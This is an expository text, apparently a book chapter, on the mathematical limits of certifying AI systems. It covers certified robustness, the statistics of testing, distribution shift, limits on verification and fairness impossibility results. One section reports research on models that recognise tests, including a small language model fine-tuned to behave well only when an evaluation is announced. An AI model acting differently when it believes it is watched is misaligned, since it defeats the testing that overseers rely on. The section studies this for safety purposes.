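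Experiments show that larger networks can be more robust, in line with the law. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on 400 of ImageNet's classes. Widening the network from about 64 million to a billion parameters raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But the law gives only a necessary condition, and adding parameters does not always help. Doubling the depth of one network from 64 to 128 layers did not improve certified accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with existing methods, reaching human robustness on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

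### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* turns any classifier into one with a certified radius, without looking inside it. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version in 2019. It has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value of each copy.
2. Run the original classifier on all the copies.
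3. Return the most common answer, A.
4. Use the counts to find a lower limit pA on the probability of A under noise, and an upper limit pB on the probability of any other answer.

The smoothed classifier, which always returns the likeliest answer under noise, then gives answer A for every input within the Euclidean radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps heavily with the old cloud, which limits how far the probability of A can fall. The limit comes from the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, used earlier to show that errors lie close to noisy pictures. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, for which the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). The probability of the runner-up rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). These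 two bounds are equal when r equals R, so no shorter move can change the answer.

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the bounds on pA and pB are estimated from a sample. Hu and colleagues report that users typically keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1%, and that certifying one picture takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the classifier. More runs increase the radius only slightly. If the classifier gives the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.6, and with 100,000 copies it is about 1.9. More noise increases the radius in the formula, but it also obscures the picture, so the classifier makes more mistakes and pA falls.

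### The dimension barrier for per-pixel guarantees

An attacker who changes each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by c moves the picture a distance of 388c. The radius of 1.16 therefore covers such attacks only if c is at most 0.003, which is less than one grey level (0.0039). For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the same radius covers changes of up to about five grey levels per value.

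To guarantee robustness to changes of up to 4/255 per value on ImageNet, a common benchmark, R would have to be 6.1. With pA at 0.99, σ would have to be 2.6, so the typical noise on each value would be more than twice the range from black to white. No classifier could recognise 99% of copies this noisy.

A different kind of noise does not help. Avrim Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a noise distribution gives a per-pixel guarantee of ε for every possible base classifier, its standard deviation on nearly every value must grow in proportion to ε√n. An attacker can change all n values by ε at once, which moves the input a Euclidean distance of ε√n, and only strong noise can mask a change that large.

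The theorem applies to methods that treat the classifier as a black box and must work for any classifier. It does not cover a verifier that reads the weights, but exact verification is computationally hard. The barrier also matters less for small images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that converting Euclidean guarantees from smoothing into per-pixel guarantees has achieved state-of-the-art certified per-pixel robustness.

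Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant offer an alternative to smoothing. For example, if a two-class network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 decides by the sign of its output, an output of 0.5 means that no change to the input with a Euclidean length below 0.5 can alter the decision. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such a certificate takes a single run of the network. It also holds with certainty, at least when the network is computed without rounding errors. The difficulty is keeping the constant low without making the network too rigid to learn. The constants of successive layers multiply, so designers use layers that preserve distances, as rotations do.

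### What current classifiers achieve

The table lists leading results from work published in 2026. The first row is the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, and the second comes from Huang and colleagues. The ImageNet result under attack is for a model that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues checked on 1,000 pictures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). The certified results are from Hu and colleagues.

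| Pictures | Permitted change | Evidence | Correct when unaltered | Correct and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Attacks | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Attacks | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | Attacks | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 0.14 | Proof | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 0.42 | Proof | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean 0.14 | Proof | 57.0% | 41.2% |
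| ImageNet | Euclidean 1 | Proof | 41.0% | 22.4% |

For comparison, the best ordinary models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet.

The certified radii are small. Within a distance of 0.14, an attacker can change one value by 36 grey levels, but can change every value of an ImageNet picture equally by less than a tenth of a level. Even a radius of 1 allows an equal change of only two-thirds of a level. Smoothing does better at these larger radii than the table suggests. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used it to certify 71% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5, with the usual small chance of a false certificate.

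The gap between proven robustness and robustness measured by attacks is widest for per-pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255, the networks used in the verification competition were proved robust on at most 35.5% of images, while the best adversarially trained networks withstand the standard attacks on about 75%. The competition networks were much smaller, which may explain some of the gap. The rest could be vulnerability that the attacks have missed or robustness that no method can yet prove, and the scores alone do not show which.

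### Changes that a guarantee does not cover

A certified answer can still be wrong, and the certificate covers only a narrow range of changes. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but can change pixel values along sharp edges by almost their full range, which puts the shifted image outside a small certified radius. Rotations, shadows and stickers on a road sign also fall outside it. Robustness carries over only partly between the per-pixel and Euclidean measures of change. An ImageNet model that Huang's group trained against per-pixel changes classified 56.4% of pictures correctly under per-pixel attacks of 4/255, but 47.6% under attacks of Euclidean length 2. A certificate also does not protect against tampering with the training data.

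Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, so it predicts how often certificates will be available in deployment only if new inputs resemble the test inputs. A system can compute the radius for each new picture, which at least shows when a guarantee is missing.

Robust networks can disagree sharply with people on pictures far from their training data. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two answers was right. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, since exactly one of the two classifiers could match each person's choice, but none of the four was noticeably closer to human judgement than the others. The results for 17 other robust classifiers are better evidence, because those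 classifiers had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, higher robust accuracy did not go with closer agreement with people, so a buyer who needs a classifier to match human judgement has to test for that separately.

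## What testing can and cannot establish

When nobody can prove that a system meets its specification, the main evidence is usually a record of tests. A record without failures limits how high the system's failure rate could plausibly be, but it does not prove anything for certain.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with the same probability p, independently of the other trials. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p is 3/n, this is e⁻³, or about 5%, and if p is larger, n passes in a row are even less likely. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is at most one in a million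 takes about three million.

If a system's true failure rate is above 3/n, a tester who uses the rule will wrongly accept it less than 5% of the time. The 95% comes from this error rate. It is not the probability that a particular system is good enough, which also depends on how plausible that was before the tests.

The rule works for any system, including one that nobody understands, because it uses only the test results. But the system must stay the same after the tests, and the test cases must come from the same distribution as the cases the system meets in use. Somebody also has to notice every failure, which is easier for a car crash than for bad medical advice.

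### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

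Other claims require more driving, as the table shows. All figures are for 95% confidence, and those in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
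| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With even one death, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Detecting a 5% improvement instead of a 20% one would take 215 billion miles.

A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, asked why RAND assumed only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is fair, but a fleet of that size is already in public use, so people on the road bear the risk that the tests were supposed to rule out. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would die in the first 275 million miles.

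### What driverless fleets have shown

The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around five American cities. At its earlier pace of over four million miles a week, it would have passed RAND's figure of 275 million in early July. But that figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of up to about eight, which is still less than a seventh of 58. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

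The company made these calculations itself, but they rest on crash reports that federal rules require. The figures for human drivers come from police records, exclude freeways, and are adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

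The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries on these streets is therefore strong, but it is much weaker for deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with none would be barely enough to show that the cars are no worse. The record also does not cover places unlike those where the cars have driven. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

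Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that RAND's calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. A software update breaks this assumption. Strictly, the count then starts again from zero, unless the company has other reason to believe the update did not make the cars worse.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a much stricter target, usually less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems in passenger aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is not excessive because, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a given system would still have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many such systems.

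By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

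Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by calculating how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to keep working. If an observer starts with no opinion about the system, then after t hours without a failure, the probability that it will last another s hours is t/(t + s). It therefore has an even chance of lasting another t hours. After a thousand hours without a failure, the probability that it will last a billion more is only about one in a million. Prior knowledge can improve these odds, but then most of the confidence comes from that knowledge and not from the test.

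Engineers have tried several ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the rate of improvement. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In one military control system, twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs to the aviation target. For five of them, finding the last bug before reaching the target would alone take more than 100,000 years.

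Another approach is for separate teams to write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Confirming independence by testing would also take too long. If joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years will probably reveal none, and the rate would still be 100 times the target.

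Simulation can save much of the time that testing would otherwise take. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computers have made far longer tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator resembles reality and whether the program that judges the results recognises every failure. They also say they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the budget.

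Standards bodies often require good development practices instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini object that hardly anyone has measured how often these practices succeed. Even a perfect record would not help much. If a method has produced ten products and all ten met the target, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next one a 92% (11/12) chance of meeting it.

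### When the data change

Suppose a driverless car completes 300,000 test trips without a failure, so its failure rate is probably at most 1 in 100,000. If only 1% of the trips (3,000) were in heavy rain, the tests show only that the failure rate in heavy rain is probably at most 1 in 1,000. In a city where 30% of trips are in heavy rain, the overall failure rate could be 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the original limit. If the tests included no snow, they set no limit for a city with snow.

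This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data in the tests and the data in use. The calculation for rain links the two by assuming that the car is no more likely to fail on a rainy trip in the new city than in the old one. *Conformal prediction*, which attaches error rates to individual predictions, needs a similar assumption.

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a general limit for classifiers in 2010. The error rate on new data is at most the sum of

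- the error rate on the old data;
- the difference between the two sets of inputs, measured by how much more often two classifiers of the same type can disagree on one set than on the other;
- the lowest combined error rate that any single classifier of that type can reach on the old and new data.

A model's error rate on new data is at most the sum of three terms: its error rate on the original kind of data, a measure of how much the inputs differ between the two, and the lowest combined error that any single model of the same type could achieve on both. If these are 2%, 5% and 1%, the error rate on the new data is at most 8%. A developer can estimate the difference between the inputs without knowing the right answers. But the last term depends on the right answers for the new data, which the developer usually lacks, so the developer has to assume it is small.

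The assumption can fail even if the inputs look the same. Suppose a classifier has learned that "sick" in a product review signals a complaint, and a company uses the classifier on reviews by teenagers who mean the word as praise. The words may be equally common in both sets of reviews, so the measured difference is zero, but the classifier gets the teenagers' reviews wrong. No classifier that uses only the words can be right for both groups, which makes the last term large.

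Littlewood and Strigini, writing about ordinary software, note that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knows how to measure an environment's demands well enough to predict the difference.

### Two systems that pass the same tests

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a small example of what a finite set of tests can miss. Each system takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the number is above the system's cut-off, and 0 otherwise. The specification requires the answer 1 on at least 95% of the range, so the cut-off must be at most 0.05. A system with a cut-off of 0.04 complies and one with 0.06 does not, but their answers differ only on inputs between those two values. If a tester tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, both systems answer 1 every time. A sound verifier given only these answers must withhold approval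 from both systems, and it is incomplete because one of them complies.

More tests narrow the gaps, but n tests always leave one at least 1/(n + 1) wide. Agarwal uses this to calculate a minimum share of compliant systems that a sound tester will reject. But the calculation places the limit in the middle of a gap after the tester has chosen the tests. A tester who knows that the limit is 0.05 can test at 0.05, where the compliant system answers 1 and the non-compliant one answers 0. This works because every system in the example has a single cut-off. A neural network can misbehave in a small region anywhere, so the tester generally has no such point to try. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model's maker can also hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will detect.

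### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable when the specification covers an open-ended range of inputs, though a verifier can have any two of these properties. Her computational argument relies on the results on earlier pages that exact verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Her statistical argument is that a tractable verifier can run only a limited number of tests, so it must give the same verdict on any two systems that give the same results on all of them.

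The statistical argument works only if the verifier is limited to testing, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself as input. In the threshold example, a verifier can read the cut-off and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and almost instantaneous. This contradicts Agarwal's claim that even a verifier able to solve any NP problem could not distinguish 0.04 from 0.06 without a test between them.

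The trilemma holds without this argument, because proving that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable also proves that no verifier has all three properties. For ReLU networks, though, the conclusion then depends on P and NP being different. If they were equal, a fast, exact verifier for linear specifications would exist, so Agarwal's claim that the statistical barrier would still rule it out is wrong. Gumbau Mezquita derives the same trilemma from computational complexity alone.

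Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units and tried to prove that its output is at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bounds proved this for a smaller square covering 49% of the region but failed for squares covering 64% or more. They failed either because they were too loose or because the property is false somewhere. An exact method would easily determine whether the property holds, since 32 straight lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each. Agarwal presents the failure as the gap that her statistical theorem predicts, but interval bounds are computed from the weights, not from tests.

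### What access to the weights changes

A verifier that reads a network's weights can prove a property for infinitely many inputs in one calculation, which no number of tests can do. For large networks, however, computing time replaces missing information as the main obstacle.

The theoretical results are worse for transformers than for ReLU networks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that checking even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers whose attention always selects exactly one position. Some cases therefore require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and no polynomial-time method exists, whether or not P equals NP. Commercial language models spread their attention over many positions, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

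Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of behaviour that the tests did not trigger, but failing to find any does not prove there are none.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Distribution shift is harder to handle if the system responds to the difference between tests and use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with three imaginary agents that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails around the bridge, but only half of the layouts in use do. The first agent always avoids the lava. The second relies on the guardrails and gets lost without them. The third favors shorter routes and takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees too few guardrails. If all three pass every test, the rule of three gives each a failure rate of at most 0.3%, yet the third will take the shortcut in about half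 of the layouts it meets in use.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem generalises the example. If the tests are finite and some possible systems behave identically in them but differently elsewhere, the tests cannot tell those systems apart. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result. Repeating the same kind of test does not help. The limit applies even when the system does not intend to deceive, because an agent that merely depends on guardrails produces the same test record as one that exploits their absence.

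To show that such systems are easy to make, he fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. The model complied perfectly when the context openly announced an evaluation, but behaved differently when the context only implied one. This shows that ordinary training can produce the problem, but not how often it occurs in models that nobody has trained to have it.

The paper's most useful result for testers is a limit on how far behaviour can differ. Let V be the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any behaviour, and let I be the amount of information that the system's observations carry about which of the two it is in. Then

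V ≤ √(2I),

where I is measured in natural units, from 0 if the observations reveal nothing to 0.69 if they give the answer away. At 0.69 the formula allows any difference at all. If the best possible guess is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most 10 percentage points.

Making tests resemble real use helps, but not enough to rule out rare disasters. If a system can guess with 55% accuracy whether it is being tested, it could cause no harm in tests and still cause harm in up to 10% of real uses. To keep the difference between the rates of harm in tests and in real use below one in a million by this argument alone, the system's best guess could be right no more than 50.00005% of the time. Any ordinary difference between test questions and real ones, such as their topics or length, would let it guess more accurately than that.

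Santos-Grueiro suggests adding evidence from inside the model, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to show that a particular internal feature corresponds to reliably good behaviour. For the period they cover, records of actual use, such as Waymo's, don't depend on tests resembling real use, but no such records exist before deployment.

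## Fairness criteria that cannot all hold

Proofs and tests both check a system against a specification. Fairness has several reasonable specifications, and mathematicians have proved that no useful system can meet all of them unless the outcome it predicts is equally common in each group or its predictions are perfect. The modern proofs grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

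### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. It counted a new arrest as reoffending and a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend had scored 5 or more, against 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, but only 28% of black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

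Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica* and argued that the tool's predictions were equally reliable for both races. ProPublica's own figures largely support this, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a score of 5 or more later reoffended.

The table gives the main measures for both groups, calculated from ProPublica's counts. The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is true.

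| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate: share with a score of 5 or more | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| Precision (PPV): share of those selected who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False-positive rate (FPR): share of non-reoffenders selected | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate (FNR): share of reoffenders not selected | 28.0% | 47.7% |

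ProPublica judged fairness by *equal error rates*, which requires every group to have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate. Northpointe judged it by *predictive parity*, which requires every group to have the same precision. The corresponding criterion for scores is *calibration within groups*, which requires, for example, that the predicted outcome occur for 30% of the people in each group who have a score of 30%. A third criterion, *equal selection rates*, requires the tool to select the same share of each group. COMPAS came close to predictive parity but missed equal error rates and equal selection rates by a wide margin.

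ProPublica's base rates are too high because it failed to exclude some reoffenders for whom two years had not passed since their score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects this error, which lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also lowers precision, but it hardly changes the error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

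### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Suppose a tool that flags likely reoffenders has a precision of 70% and misses 30% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend. The tool flags 350 of them, and a precision of 70% means it also flags 150 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, or 30%. In the second group, 200 people will reoffend. The tool flags 140 of them, along with 60 of the 800 people who will not reoffend, or 7.5%. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though the tool has the same precision and miss rate in both.

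The same reasoning works for any base rate p. The tool correctly selects a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct selection there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong selections by the share of non-reoffenders, 1 − p, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no wrong selections or no correct ones. In the example, a developer can equalise the false-positive rates only by giving up equal PPV or equal FNR. If the tool selected 30% of the non-reoffenders in the second group as well, it would select 240 of them along with the 140 reoffenders, and its PPV there would fall to 37%.

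The formula also shows how much of COMPAS's gap in false-positive rates comes from base rates. A tool with COMPAS's overall precision (61%) and false-negative rate (37%) in both groups would have had false-positive rates of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white ones, a gap of 16 percentage points compared with the actual 21. If both groups had instead had COMPAS's overall error rates, precision would have differed, with 67% of the selected black defendants reoffending but only 56% of the selected white ones.

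### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people for whom it is false.

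The theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

If a score is calibrated within a group, its average over the group equals the base rate p. The balance conditions require the average score of the positive class, a, and that of the negative class, b, to be the same in every group. Then p = pa + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b. This gives b = 1 − a for a group with a base rate of 0.5 and b = (1 − a)/4 for a group with a base rate of 0.2. Both equations hold only if a = 1 and b = 0, so that everyone in the positive class scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

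When base rates are equal, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three conditions, but it can't tell people apart. More informative scores may also meet them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any exist.

The result holds for any method of computing the score. It holds even if the developer knows the true probability for every combination of recorded characteristics, so better statistics cannot avoid it while some uncertainty remains. It also applies to a judge or caseworker who assigns probabilities without a computer.

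Equal selection rates conflict with both calibration and equal error rates. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when base rates differ, no two of these three criteria can hold together for a score that is informative but imperfect. If a score is calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. A tool that selects 70% of reoffenders and 30% of non-reoffenders in every group has equal error rates, but it selects 50% of a group whose base rate is 0.5 and 38% of one whose base rate is 0.2. These selection rates would be equal only if the tool selected reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often, and then its selections would not help predict who reoffends.

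### A total that depends on accuracy

These theorems rule out perfect fairness by all criteria at once, but they leave open how large the violations have to be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × group difference.

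Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' actual rates of the positive outcome among people with the same score. The weights are larger where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The mean squared error is the average of (score − outcome)², counting the outcome as 1 or 0. The group difference is one group's share of the positive class minus its share of the negative class.

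In an example with two groups of equal size and base rates of 50% and 20%, the first group makes up 71% of the reoffenders and 38% of the others, so the group difference is 0.33. One simple score gives everyone 0.35, the overall base rate. Its mean squared error is 0.2275, so the violations add up to 0.075. All of this is miscalibration, because people who score 0.35 have a 50% risk in the first group and a 20% risk in the second. Another simple score gives each person the base rate of their own group. It is perfectly calibrated within groups, but members of the first group score 0.3 higher whether or not they reoffend, so all of its violation is imbalance. Its mean squared error is slightly lower, at 0.205, so the total falls to 0.068.

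Halving the mean squared error would halve the total fairness violation. Elzayn and Goldin therefore regard accuracy and fairness as complements. On the COMPAS data, they found that methods designed to reduce one violation tended to increase another, as well as the total, because these methods made the score less accurate.

The total is a poor measure of unfairness, however, because violations in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose half of each group reoffends, and a score predicts one group perfectly but gives everyone in the other 0.5. The base rates are equal, so the total is zero. Yet non-reoffenders score 0 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, while reoffenders score 1 and 0.5, an equal gap in the opposite direction. Elzayn and Goldin note that the identity allows such offsets and say they don't mean to endorse them. A regulator who cares about the largest single gap has to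 measure it directly, since a more accurate score may have a smaller total but a larger gap.

The result also depends on the outcome being yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome is an amount spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, and its members are spread evenly within each. This score is calibrated within groups, and people with the same outcome have the same score. It therefore meets all three conditions, even though it is imperfect and the groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3. The conflict that arises in predicting whether someone will default may thus not arise in predicting how much they will earn.

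### Why no checklist certifies fairness

Researchers were already proposing incompatible definitions of a fair educational test in the 1960s and 1970s, and the list of criteria has kept growing. Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ in any way, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list, however long, and still violate another.

A criterion in this sense takes a quantity that can be calculated from a person's data and requires its average to be the same in both groups. For the selection rate, the quantity is 1 for people the tool selects and 0 for everyone else. Two groups can have the same average income but a different spread of incomes, or the same average and spread but a different proportion of very high earners. A finite list of criteria covers only some of the infinitely many such comparisons. The proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow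 in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion requires the arrow's length in one direction to be zero, but the arrow can still extend in directions that no criterion on the list measures.

The theorem assumes that fairness means identical data distributions across groups, so that every possible comparison between them comes out equal. Few people mean this by fairness. Under that assumption, a lender whose decisions met all the criteria above would still be unfair if applicants in one group had, on average, lived longer at their current address, even if the lender ignored addresses. The theorem also does not cover individual notions of fairness, such as treating similar people similarly, or causal ones, such as whether someone's race influenced the decision.

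For narrower notions of fairness, a finite list of criteria can be enough. A yes-or-no decision has two error rates per group, so two comparisons are enough to check whether the rates are equal across groups. Smola and Smola accept that a finite number of criteria can certify any family of comparisons built from a fixed number of components. They also show that the remaining difference shrinks as a developer adds well-chosen criteria. On the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after two criteria. The theorem is therefore a good reason to specify the criteria when calling a model "fair", but checklists can still be useful.

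### How much inequality to allow

The original theorems assume exact equality, which hardly any regulator would demand. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) reports that Andrew Bell and colleagues tested the conflict on 18 real datasets in 2023 and found many models that nearly met all the criteria when small differences were allowed.

Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness is possible only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The two results are compatible because "nearly" allows considerable departures from perfect prediction or equal base rates. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 45%. A tool can have a precision of 72% in the first group and 68% in the second, and false-negative rates of 32% and 28%. The formula gives false-positive rates of 26% and 28%, so no measure differs by more than about four points. If the second base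 rate is 20%, the same precision and false-negative rates give false-positive rates of 26% and 8%.

Smola and Smola's limit for selection rates and error rates is similarly mild when base rates are close. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in error rates must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the tool's predictive power, which is the share of reoffenders it selects minus the share of non-reoffenders. For a tool about as informative as COMPAS, with a base-rate gap of 12 points, the minimum sum is about 3.5 points. The actual sum for COMPAS was 45 points. Nearly all of that could have been avoided under these two criteria alone, but only by giving up the near-equality in precision that Northpointe defended.

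### Separating scores from decisions

Kleinberg's three conditions all apply to the same score. Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar showed that calibration and equal error rates can sometimes both hold if the score must be calibrated and the decisions based on it must have equal error rates.

Suppose a risk score takes two values in each group. They are 0.70 and 0.30 in a group where 50% reoffend, and 0.37 and 0.10 in a group where 20% reoffend. In both groups, 70% of reoffenders and 30% of non-reoffenders get the higher value, so the score is calibrated within each group, apart from rounding. If a court detains everyone who scores above 0.35, it applies the same cut-off to both groups, and in each group it detains 30% of non-reoffenders and releases 30% of reoffenders.

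This does not contradict any theorem, because the balance conditions fail. Reoffenders have an average score of 0.58 in the first group and 0.29 in the second. The decision's precision also differs, at 70% and 37%. Whether this arrangement is an improvement depends on what officials see. Officials who see the scores know that the detained members of the second group are much less dangerous, but for those who see only a recommendation to detain, the same recommendation implies a different risk in each group.

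### Changing the base rates

The arguments so far treat base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead consider people who decide whether to follow a rule by weighing the burden of compliance against the chance of a better decision. Equal base rates are one of the known exceptions to the conflict, so an institution that can change behaviour can try to make base rates equal.

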